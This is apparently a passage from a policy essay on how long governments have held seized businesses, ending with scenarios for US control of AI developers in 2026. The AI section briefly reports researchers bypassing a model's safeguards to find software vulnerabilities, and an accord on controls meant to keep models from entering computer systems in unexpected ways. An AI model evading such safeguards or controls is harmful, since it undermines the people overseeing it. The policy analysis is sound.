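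On February 27, 2026, Germany replaced the six-month terms with an indefinite trusteeship under a different law. Bundesnetzagentur's *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2026), a letter meant to reassure the companies' banks and customers, explains that European sanctions forbid business with the two companies unless a trustee or a similar barrier separates them from Rosneft. If Germany ended the trusteeship while the sanctions remained, the companies would have to stop trading at once. The trusteeship will end when the ban on business with them ends.

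The United States added to the pressure in October 2025 by sanctioning Rosneft. It exempted the German units only until April 2026, and some refinery contractors reportedly refused to sign agreements that ran past that month. OSW's *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft's German assets from US sanctions* (2026) reports that Washington made the exemption indefinite on March 5, a week after the new German order, but describes the arrangement as temporary by nature. Berlin would prefer Rosneft to sell voluntarily, which would avoid retaliation and compensation claims, but it has also considered nationalizing the assets and reselling them.

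Rosneft sued over the indefinite trusteeship, but its lawsuit is on hold, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026), a German news report from October. A court is therefore unlikely to end the trusteeship soon. A sale would end it by giving the units a new owner, and a peace settlement that lifted the sanctions could return them to Rosneft.

### Nexperia and British Steel

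Two recent takeovers were by governments that were not themselves at war. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 emergency law on the supply of goods to gain the power to block or undo decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The Dutch government wanted to keep Nexperia from moving operations to China. China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's chips, which European car makers depended on. The minister suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days.

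Wingtech did not get control back. In October 2025 the Enterprise Chamber, a company court in Amsterdam, had suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and moved control of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia to a Dutch lawyer. The court found "well-founded reasons to doubt" that the company was being managed correctly, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Nexperia's own executives had brought the case. The court's measures did not depend on the minister's order, so they outlasted it.

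On November 11, 2026, the court went further and barred Wingtech from interfering with the business or the officials it had appointed. Wingtech says the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million. It told the Shanghai stock exchange that the officials had proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest to outside investors. The officials deny preparing to sell a majority stake, but they are asking investors about both majority and minority stakes, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). They also warn that returning control to Wingtech could endanger Nexperia's operations because of export controls in several countries.

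Wingtech intends to appeal the November ruling, which it calls an interim measure that leaves the main dispute undecided, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Wingtech also has bargaining power because it controls Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries in practice. Nexperia has already split between those subsidiaries and the rest of the company, a division the officials say they are not seeking.

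The minister's order and the court's measures need separate entries. The order gave the minister a veto but not possession, so it fits production controls better than seizure, and the government dropped it in less than two months. The court's measures took control from the owner, Wingtech, but a court imposed them, and they were still in force after thirteen months. A forecast in October 2025 that the Dutch government would back down within a year would have been right, even though Wingtech had not regained control.

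British Steel moved toward permanent state ownership. In early 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was considering closing the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the UK that make steel from raw materials. On April 12, Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct the company. Jingye kept its shares, and the law gave ministers no power to transfer them, so Parliament had to pass a second one, the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026. *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (Kirka, 2026) reports that the government nationalized the company on July 16, 2026, 460 days after the first law passed, and that an independent valuer will decide whether Jingye gets any compensation.

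This was the second time within seven years that the state had run the company. It had collapsed in May 2019, and a government official ran it, with public money covering the losses, until Jingye bought it in March 2020. A study of that episode in 2020 would have recorded a return to private control in less than ten months. But Jingye had bought the same old furnaces, and they were still losing money five years later.

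### Foreign owners

Apart from the five Ukrainian companies, every business in the cases since 2022 belonged to a foreign company. Almost every American seizure on Frankfurter's list took property from American owners. This difference in ownership could partly explain why American returns were quick and European ones slow.

In both world wars, the United States seized the property of German companies under separate laws on enemy property and was slow to return it. In December 1918 it auctioned the American business of the drug maker Bayer to an American company. In 1942 it seized General Aniline and Film, a chemical and photographic company under German control, and did not sell the shares to the public until 1965.

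The motives differ as well. A government that seizes a plant over a strike wants the owner to run it again once the strike is settled. Germany took Rosneft's refineries because of who owned them, so returning them would bring the problem back. The same is largely true of Nexperia. British Steel is less clear, because the immediate problem was its planned closure, and an unprofitable British owner might also have decided to close it. A useful question about any new seizure is whether the government objects to something the owner did or to the owner itself.

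### How to record cases that have not ended

The table lists the recent cases in the common format. "Last check" is the latest date for which evidence shows that the state, or a court's appointees, still had control.

| Business | Taken | Returned, or last check | Time | To whom, and what stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Ukrainian companies | Nov. 6, 2022 | Still held, July 1, 2025 | At least 31 months | Nobody yet |
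| Ariston's Russian unit | April 26, 2024 | March 26, 2025 | 334 days | Ariston; no lasting change recorded |
| Danone's Russian unit | July 16, 2023 | March 2024 | About 8 months | Danone, which sold to a Russian buyer by May |
| Fortum's Russian unit | April 25, 2023 | Still held, July 1, 2025 | At least 26 months | Nobody yet |
| SEFE | April 4, 2022 | Still held, October 2026 | At least 54 months | Nobody yet; Germany is preparing a sale |
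| Rosneft's German units | Sept. 16, 2022 | Still held, October 2026 | At least 48 months | Nobody yet |
| Nexperia, minister's order | Sept. 30, 2025 | Suspended Nov. 19, 2025 | 50 days | No transfer; the court's measures continued |
| Nexperia, court's measures | October 2025 | Still in force, Nov. 16, 2026 | At least 13 months | Nobody yet |
| British Steel | April 12, 2025 | Still held, July 16, 2026 | At least 15 months | Nobody yet; the state became the owner |

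The last-check dates do not have to match, because an early last check loses some information in a Kaplan-Meier calculation but does not bias the result. Extending Fortum's entry to December 2026 without checking would be worse, because a case that had ended in a sale or return would be counted as open. A forecaster should update the older entries before relying on them.

Two of the three Russian takeovers ended within a year, and the third, Fortum, had not ended after 26 months. It would be a mistake for a forecaster to drop Fortum because it has not ended, which would make all Russian takeovers appear to end within a year, or to count it as permanent, which would make a third of them appear never to end.

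Each case lasts from the first day of government control until the business returns to private hands, even if the form of control changes. SEFE moved from trusteeship to state ownership after seven months, and British Steel moved from ministerial direction to state ownership after fifteen. Neither business has returned to private hands, so both cases remain open.

But nationalized companies can't be treated as ordinary open cases either, because they are unlikely to be returned at the pace the Kaplan-Meier method assumes. Suppose a government takes control of ten businesses, nationalizes two after six months, returns four after a year and still has the other four. If the two nationalized businesses drop out of the calculation at six months, four of the remaining eight were returned within a year, or 50 percent. If they stay in the count as businesses that were not returned, the figure is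 40 percent. An owner who wants to know the chance of getting a business back needs the second figure. Statisticians call this competing risks, because one kind of ending prevents another.

SEFE also needs two entries for "reversed", one for its return to Gazprom and one for its sale to private investors. Gazprom has almost no chance of getting the company back, since its unit no longer has any shares in it, but there is a high chance that private investors will own most of SEFE by the end of 2028.

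Planned endings are a reason to adjust a forecast, but they do not belong in the "Returned" column. Germany has a deadline for SEFE, but Ukraine's law ties the return to the end of martial law, and Rosneft's trusteeship depends on sanctions. Martial law and sanctions could each end next spring or in ten years.

For Ukraine's five companies and Rosneft's German units, it helps to time the emergency and its aftermath separately, as with the American railroads. At the last check, the emergency had not ended in either case. Both cases are evidence that emergencies can last for years, but they don't yet show how quickly either government would give up control afterward. A forecaster who counted them as slow returns would be mistaking the length of the war for government delay.

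## Turning the cases into a rate and a speed

Within a year, governments gave up about two-thirds of the single businesses they had seized. They were much slower to return whole industries, except those seized because of a strike. Of the eight industries they took for other reasons, none came back in less than a year, and four stayed in government hands for more than four years. The United States has kept nuclear weapons in government hands for eighty years. A single average across all these cases would mislead a forecaster about any of them.

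### Pooling the cases

The pool has 101 entries, of which 82 are the dated seizures on Frankfurter's list. The others are the 1952 steel seizure, the radio stations that passed to RCA, the four British takeovers of railways and mines, nine takeovers of single businesses outside the United States, and four parts of the American atomic industry.

Each decision counts as one entry, so Ukraine's five companies are a single entry, and the ocean cables of 1918 are grouped with the telephone and telegraph lines. The pool excludes Nexperia because the Dutch minister never took possession and a court imposed the later measures. It also excludes factories the U.S. government built for itself and enemy property it seized under separate laws. Frankfurter rarely records who received a business, so his cases are counted as returns to the owner unless there is evidence to the contrary.

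| Group | Entries | Possession ended | Original owners got it back | Full reversal | Still held at last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American single businesses, 1917–1952 | 67 | 67 | 66 | 65 | 0 |
| Single businesses elsewhere, from 1943 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Whole industries taken over strikes, 1943–1952 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Whole industries taken for other reasons, from 1862 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
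| Atomic industry, four parts | 4 | 3 | None had owners | 0 | 1 |
| All | 101 | 94 (93%) | 85 (84%) | 81 (80%) | 7 |

"Single businesses" includes local groups of employers, such as the San Francisco machine shops. For each part of the atomic industry, possession ended when Congress let private firms own that part. The telephone and telegraph lines are among the industries taken for reasons other than labor disputes because there was no strike when Wilson took them, although Frankfurter gives labor difficulties as the reason.

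York Safe & Lock lost part of its business, so its owners don't count as having got it back. Brewster's shareholders got their company back but had signed away their votes, so that was not a full reversal. The full-reversal column is an upper limit because it would include any case where a new control went unrecorded.

### How quickly control ended

The totals above count Short Brothers, which the British government held for 46 years, the same as the Toledo machine shops, which the U.S. government held for two days. The next table shows the share of entries in which government control had ended by each date, regardless of who received the business.

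| Time since the taking | Single businesses (76) | All whole industries (21) | Industries, strikes (13) | Industries, other reasons (8) | Atomic industry (4) | All (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17% | 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 90 days | 37% | 24% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| One year | 68% | 52% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Three years | 88% | 76% | 100% | 38% | 0% | 82% |
| Ten years | 94% | 90% | 100% | 75% | 25% | 90% |

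The median time to return is about five months for single businesses, 134 days for industries seized because of strikes, and more than three and a half years for the other eight industries. The telephone and telegraph lines are a borderline case, because they were returned 371 days after Frankfurter's starting date but exactly 365 days after the Post Office took possession. Counting them as returned within a year would raise the one-year return rate for those eight industries from zero to one in eight.

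Of the 76 single businesses, 13 were returned within 30 days, 28 within 90 days and 52 within a year. These are simple counts because every open case has already lasted more than a year. Beyond that, some businesses were still in government hands when last checked, so the later figures need the Kaplan-Meier method. It drops a business from the calculation after its last check without changing the estimated share still held.

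| Day | What happened | Left under observation | Share still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 52 of the 76 had come back | 24 | 24/76 = 31.6% |
| 384 to 447 | Eight more returns | 16 | 16/76 = 21.1% |
| 460 | Last check on British Steel | 15 | 21.1% |
| 498 to 734 | Five returns | 10 | 21.1% × 10/15 = 14.0% |
| 798 | Last check on Fortum's Russian unit | 9 | 14.0% |
| 803 | Howarth Pivoted Bearings returned | 8 | 14.0% × 8/9 = 12.5% |
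| 968 | Last check on the Ukrainian companies | 7 | 12.5% |
| 1,102 | S. A. Woods returned | 6 | 12.5% × 6/7 = 10.7% |
| 1,290 | Toledo, Peoria and Western returned | 5 | 10.7% × 5/6 = 8.9% |
| About 1,480 and 1,640 | Last checks on Rosneft's German units and SEFE | 3 | 8.9% |
| 1,715 | Grand River Dam Authority returned | 2 | 8.9% × 2/3 = 5.9% |

The three-year figure of 88 percent is 100 minus the 12.5 percent still held on day 1,095, rounded up. Dropping the six open cases would have raised it to 94 percent. The ten-year figure is much less reliable because after day 1,640 it depends on only three cases, an Oklahoma dam and two British companies.

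The original owners' chances of getting their property back were lower. The share returned to them is 67 percent after one year and 84 percent after three, counting Short Brothers, Power Jets, SEFE, British Steel, Danone's Russian business and York Safe & Lock as not returned.

The steel mills were returned because a court ordered it. Treating their case as unresolved after 55 days lowers the one-year return rate for industries seized over strikes only from 85 to 83 percent.

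### Estimates from a handful of cases

Two of Russia's three takeovers, those of Ariston's and Danone's units, ended within a year. That is a rate of 67 percent, but three cases are too few to forecast the next one at exactly that rate. If the third takeover had also ended within a year, the rate would have been 100 percent.

A simple correction is to treat every return rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely at first, then weight each by how well it predicts what happened. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of two returns and one failure in three cases is 3*r*²(1 − *r*). Averaging the possible rates with those weights gives 60 percent. Adding one imagined return and one imagined failure to the record always gives the same result as this averaging, in this case (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 60 percent. Nine-tenths of the weight lies between 25 and 90 percent.

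| Question | Record | Estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a Russian takeover end within a year? | 2 of 3 | 60% | 25–90% |
| Does control of a single business outside the United States end within a year? | 2 of 9 | 27% | 9–51% |
| Does control of an industry, taken for reasons other than a strike, end within three years? | 3 of 8 | 40% | 17–66% |
| Does such a takeover end in a full reversal? | 2 of 8 | 30% | 10–55% |
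| Does a government open a new weapons technology to private owners within three years? | 0 of 1 | 33% | 3–78% |

The last row counts the atomic industry once, because one act of Congress created the government monopoly over all four parts. The 33 percent comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, and a forecaster with better reasons for a lower number should use that instead. The width of the range is more useful, because it shows how little one case can establish.

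The estimate for the Russian cases also depends on the starting assumption. The American rate for single businesses, 75 percent within a year, is a poor one, since Russia took its businesses because of who owned them. A forecaster who used it anyway, and gave it the weight of ten cases, would get (7.5 + 2) / (10 + 3), or 73 percent.

### Twenty-five returns from one order

Many of the 76 single businesses were returned for the same reason, so they amount to fewer than 76 independent cases. On August 25, 1945, eleven days after Japan surrendered, Truman's *Termination of Possession of Certain Property Taken by the Government* (1945) ordered officials to return everything they held under 26 seizure orders "as soon as practicable". Two of the orders covered the San Francisco machine shops, so the 26 correspond to 25 of Frankfurter's entries, almost a third of his dated list. Those entries were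 24 single businesses or local groups and the soft-coal industry.

The officer in charge of each plant chose its return date, with the approval of the Director of Economic Stabilization, so the dates varied. Frankfurter dates four of the returns to the day of the order, while a refinery in Lake Charles, Louisiana, did not go back until December 23. The Justia transcription of the list gives August 3 as the return date for a Humble Oil plant in Texas. The true date is probably August 31 with a digit missing, and correcting it would not change any share in the tables above.

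If those 24 businesses are really one event, the sample is worth about nine independent cases by one measure. Statisticians calculate this by dividing the square of the number of cases by the sum of the squared group sizes, here 76² / (24² + 52). The 90 percent range for the one-year rate is 59 to 76 percent with 76 independent cases, but 39 to 85 percent with six returns in nine cases.

Nine is too pessimistic, because the 24 seizures began at different times and lasted between 36 and 1,290 days. But a forecaster should still use a range closer to the wider one. The shared cause makes the one-year rate much less certain, though it doesn't move it far, since leaving out all 24 only lowers it from 68 to 65 percent.

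The whole-industry entries overlap in a different way, because the 21 takeovers involve only nine industries in two countries. American coal mines and railroads account for eight of the eleven takeovers that ended within a year. The government soon seized some of the mines again, so those eight returns should count for less than they do in the table.

### Cases the lists leave out

Frankfurter's list is so well documented that it dominates any pool that includes it. Labor seizures since 1941 make up 63 of the 101 entries, and most were short. Seventy-five percent of the American single businesses were returned within a year, compared with two of the nine elsewhere. Part of this gap must reflect real differences, such as the recent takeovers of foreign-owned companies. But the nine cases are also well known, and nobody has compiled a British or German equivalent of Frankfurter's appendix that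 would include forgotten ones.

The American list covers only seizures by presidents, so it also leaves out any by states. Willcox and Landis found that six states had laws allowing seizures in labor disputes by 1948: Kansas, Massachusetts, Missouri, New Jersey, North Dakota and Virginia. State seizures over strikes were probably short, so omitting them may make returns look slightly slower than they were.

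Takeovers that went by another name cause the opposite error. Hayes's *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* describes three cases in which the German state overrode the owners of important businesses. It forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers in 1933, made private companies finance a new synthetic fuel company, Brabag, in 1934, and all but confiscated the Salzgitter iron ore fields in 1937. A search for seizures could miss all three, because on paper they were a sale, an investment and a mining reorganization. They happened before the war, so they do not belong in this pool, but wartime governments can use the same methods. Britain, for example, took Short Brothers by acquiring its shares.

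Adding 28 single businesses that governments kept for more than a year would lower the one-year rate from 68 to 50 percent. That is a lot of cases to have overlooked, but not impossible across all the countries that fought in the two world wars. In the smaller classes, a few missing cases would be enough to change the answer. Adding four industries that governments took for reasons other than a strike and kept for more than three years would lower the three-year rate from three in eight to three in twelve.

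### Higgs and the ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs would object that all these rates measure the wrong thing. *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) describes what he called the ratchet effect, in which American government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterward, but not to its old size. On this view, a forecaster can correctly predict that the government will return a business and still miss the lasting growth in government.

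Higgs's evidence is mostly historical. His *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (2013) argues that wars push governments toward nationalizing production and regulating consumption, with examples from the Confederacy to Richard Nixon's wage and price controls during the Vietnam War. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) adds that the *Federal Register*, which publishes federal rules, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023. But that does not show that crises caused the growth.

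Critics have focused on that gap. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. He adds that many Western governments were already growing before 1914.

Statistical tests that measure spending give the thesis little support. Holcombe (1993) examined U.S. federal spending since 1800 and found apparent ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After he corrected for war-related spending and for the similarity between one year's budget and the next, only the First World War and the Depression clearly remained. Both coincided with a change in the long-run growth rate, which he thinks is the real puzzle. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government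 Expenditure*, used Swedish and British data since the early nineteenth century. They found some signs of a ratchet, mainly in Britain after 1948, but concluded that it does not generally cause spending growth. Even the British pattern came from spending that rose quickly in good times, which is not what Higgs described.

However, Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori, in *Wars, Redistribution, and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US*, found war-related ratchets in transfer payments and veterans' spending around the Second World War.

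Higgs replied in *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008) that economists had mistaken a claim about government's scope and power for one about its budget. He argued that wars also leave behind institutions, ideas and people. His example is the lawyers and officials who worked for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War from 1940 to 1945, and then shaped American foreign policy for decades. Counting these legacies makes the thesis more plausible but harder to test, since almost any official with a wartime past could count as evidence.

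O'Reilly and Powell's *War and the growth of government* (2015) comes closest to testing the version Higgs defends. Across all wars from 1965 to 2010, they found that war permanently expanded the scope of regulation, as Higgs argues, but had no systematic effect on the size of government, which supports his critics on spending.

The return dates in the pool provide almost no evidence about this dispute, because a government can stop running a business and keep new powers over it. In the full-reversal column, all 13 industries seized because of strikes went back to their owners without new government powers. At most two of the eight industries seized for other reasons did. Of the other six, five left the government with new powers or outright ownership, and the sixth, the radio stations, went to a new company. None of the atomic industry's four parts is as free as an ordinary business.

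So the ratchet fits the atomic industry and takeovers of whole industries for war much better than it fits takeovers prompted by strikes. Even where it fits, the war may not have caused the lasting change. Congress had begun studying railroad regulation before the 1917 takeover, and Labour had wanted to nationalize British coal and railways since 1918. The cases include no similar industries that governments left alone, so we cannot separate the effect of war from a change that was already coming.

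The lasting changes from the short labor seizures were in the workplace. Of the 63 labor seizures since 1941 that Frankfurter listed, about 35 left behind a new wage, union rule or agreement. The other 28 or so left nothing, or only terms that lapsed when the officials left. Most of the lasting changes benefited workers, and none gave the government a continuing say in the business.

Past seizures may also have made presidents more willing to seize again. Higgs suggests, in an essay for the Independent Institute, that Truman took the steel mills on weak legal grounds partly because he had made so many labor seizures before and did not expect trouble. He also thinks the Supreme Court's ruling left property owners about as exposed as before, because only two justices flatly rejected an inherent presidential power to seize. If he is right, a series of quick returns could make the next seizure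 more likely, and a return rate does not measure that effect.

Nuclear weapons are the best example of the difference between size and scope. Hall and Yonk describe a paper in which Christopher Coyne and Hall argue that two successive crises, Nazi Germany and then a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, drove the growth of the American program. Coyne and Hall also try to explain why the arsenal began to shrink in the mid-1960s. The government has built and dismantled thousands of warheads since then, but it has never let a private company own one.

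## Which past cases government control of an AI developer would resemble

By December 6, 2026, the US government had not seized an AI developer. It had shut Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, out of defense work, imposed export controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days, and obtained promises of safety audits from six companies. A forecast of how a takeover would end depends on which past cases the takeover would resemble, because governments returned single businesses much sooner than industries taken for reasons other than a strike, and the United States has never given up control of nuclear weapons.

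### What the government had done by December 2026

Anthropic let the military use Claude, but its contract terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a leading AI company. Anthropic refused on February 26.

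The Pentagon did not carry out the threat. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. In the plant seizures, the government took over businesses to keep their products coming, whereas here it stopped buying from the company.

Two courts have since ruled on separate designations that the government made under different laws. In August, federal judge Rita Lin found one unlawful and wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable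 in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion had lasted 262 days when he wrote on November 20.

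In June, the government used a different power, export controls. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, officials barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

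Much of the rest of the government's influence is informal. A June 2 executive order lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday (2026)). In a September 9 letter, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind the order (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model in late June only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. It also asked AI companies to pause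 research that could help break encryption, though it is unclear whether they all did.

At the end of September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

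Trump has also talked about taking shares in AI companies. In July OpenAI proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion, according to news reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. In an interview on September 28 Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies, but when asked about buying shares he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

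His answer about nationalization is weak evidence of what will happen beyond the next few months. Wilson had assured Congress that he would wait for a strike before taking over the telegraph lines, but in 1918 he took them over without one.

### Control without ownership

None of these measures is a seizure, because no official has taken possession of a company. The accord and the vetting program are agreements, and the export controls resemble the War Production Board's limitation orders, which restricted what a manufacturer could sell while the owner kept the plant. The export controls are the only one of these measures with both a beginning and an end:

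- Taken: nothing; the controls began on June 12, 2026.
- Returned: the government lifted them on June 30, 2026, after 18 days.
- To whom: Anthropic, which had kept possession throughout.
- What stayed: Anthropic's promises of early access for government testers, quick warnings about security problems, and computing power for government research.

Anthropic had already worked with government testers for almost two years, so some of these commitments would exist without the controls. But the company was more closely tied to the government after the 18 days than before. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that investors now have to account for the risk that the government will turn the models off again.

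Some analysts expect this kind of control to keep growing without any transfer of ownership, which they call soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three stages. The government first demands information, such as test results and reports on large computing clusters. It then requires its permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, it draws the companies into classified work and directs some of their capacity. Officials would seriously consider an outright takeover only if those stages disappointed them or a crisis struck.

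The case for this view is that officials can get what they want without a takeover, such as early access, secure models and a way to keep the technology from China, while private investors carry the costs and the legal liability. The main objection is that this view treats the obstacles to a takeover as fixed. If officials came to see AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear war, they could change the law, as the British Parliament did in a single day for British Steel.

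Lighter control can also lead to ownership. The British government directed the steel company for 15 months before nationalizing it. But in the United States, Congress usually made seizure the penalty for refusing an order, and the War Production Board issued hundreds of orders without taking over the industries they covered.

If the government does go further, the past cases suggest very different lengths of control:

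| Possible next step | Closest past cases | How long control lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing one developer to serve the military | Plant seizures in which the owner defied the government | Median of 407 days for five such seizures |
| Taking over all the leading developers in a war | The railroads in 1917 | 26 months |
| Building the most advanced AI in a secret state project | Atomic energy after 1946 | 8 years for reactors; 80 years and counting for weapons |
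| Taking shares | The rescues of 2008 and 2009 | About four and a half years for General Motors; more than 17 years for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |

### Compelled service and the plant seizures

The Pentagon might order a developer to supply a model without restrictions the Pentagon objects to, then take over the company if it refuses. This is the most natural route to a seizure under current law, because several statutes allow one only after a company has refused an order. Such a takeover would resemble the seizures of S. A. Woods, Montgomery Ward and the Toledo, Peoria and Western railroad, whose owners defied the government. The median labor seizure since 1941 lasted only 95 days, but in most of those cases the owner and the government both wanted the plant back at work.

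The government may not need to seize any company, which counts against this match. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), so it has other suppliers. In March it chose to drop Anthropic rather than compel it. This argument is weaker if one company has something the others lack. In early June, according to The Cairo Review, reports suggested that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

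A model is also harder for a government to order than a shell. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario of how the dispute plays out, Anthropic agrees to give the Pentagon its newest model, but the model refuses some military requests because of how Anthropic trained it. The Pentagon demands a version without the refusals. Anthropic replies that nobody can compel it to make a product that does not exist and that the government cannot properly specify.

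In the scenario, the government wins that argument, but work at the company then slows, a few senior researchers resign, and investors start to price in political risk. The government has to rescue the company, getting board seats and more oversight in return, and ends up controlling a developer that is no longer among the best. The scenario is a thought experiment with invented details, and no AI company has been through it, so nobody knows how large these effects would be.

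Past seizures partly support the argument. Seized plants usually kept working, and the oil company Ukrnafta has expanded since the Ukrainian government took its minority shareholders' stakes in 2022. But an oil company's main assets are wells and filling stations. Coal mines are a closer comparison for an AI developer because they need willing workers, and in the spring of 1945 the anthracite miners stayed on strike through the entire seizure.

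If an AI developer's employees refused to do military work, seizing the company might not end the strike. The government could put a flag on the building and give the managers federal titles, as the US government did in 1943, but it would still depend on researchers who objected to the work and could find other jobs.

### A wartime takeover and the railroads

In a war with China, the government might take over all the leading AI developers at once. It would want output and coordination, so no settlement with a union or an owner could end the takeover. The railroads are the best American precedent, and the British railways and mines of 1914 to 1921 are similar cases.

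The accord of September 2026 already slightly resembles the railroads' pledge of April 1917, since both are promises by competitors with no enforcement mechanism. The railroads pledged to work as one system under a committee that had no legal power over them, and the government took them over before the end of the year. But pledges and preparations often aren't followed by a takeover. In December 1941 a congressional committee recommended giving the president power over telephone and telegraph lines, and Frankfurter's list includes no takeover of either industry.

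The takeover would be harder to arrange than in 1917. The government paid the railroads rent based on their average operating income over the previous three years. AI developers have grown fast on investors' money and, in jhallard's account, are far from profitable, so they could receive almost nothing under the same formula. Buying them would cost far more than renting them. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May, about $1.8 trillion in total.

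Google and Meta also develop AI inside much larger businesses, and many developers rely on computers that belong to cloud providers such as Amazon. The government would have to take over the data centers too, or rent them. The Cairo Review adds that a direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, patents and antitrust law that nobody could settle quickly. It names four developments that could make officials try anyway:

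- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, for example in cyberattacks or biology;
- a leap in capability that the government learns about too late;
- military dependence on AI so deep that commanders demand guaranteed access;
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

If the government did take over an AI developer, its control would probably end the way its control of the railroads did in 1920. Congress kept the railroads for months after the armistice while it wrote new rules for them, and it gave regulators wider powers when it returned the lines to their owners. AI has even fewer settled rules now than railroads had then. In its post on the export controls, Anthropic itself calls for strong regulation of all the leading developers. Congress would be unlikely to return the companies without such regulation, so a partial reversal is more likely than a full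 one.

### A secret state project and atomic energy

Officials could also decide that the most advanced AI is a weapon and build it themselves. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sketches how such a program might work. She notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to claim the computing power that private developers need, which would stop their largest training runs without nationalizing any company. Lawyers dispute whether this would be feasible, she adds, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

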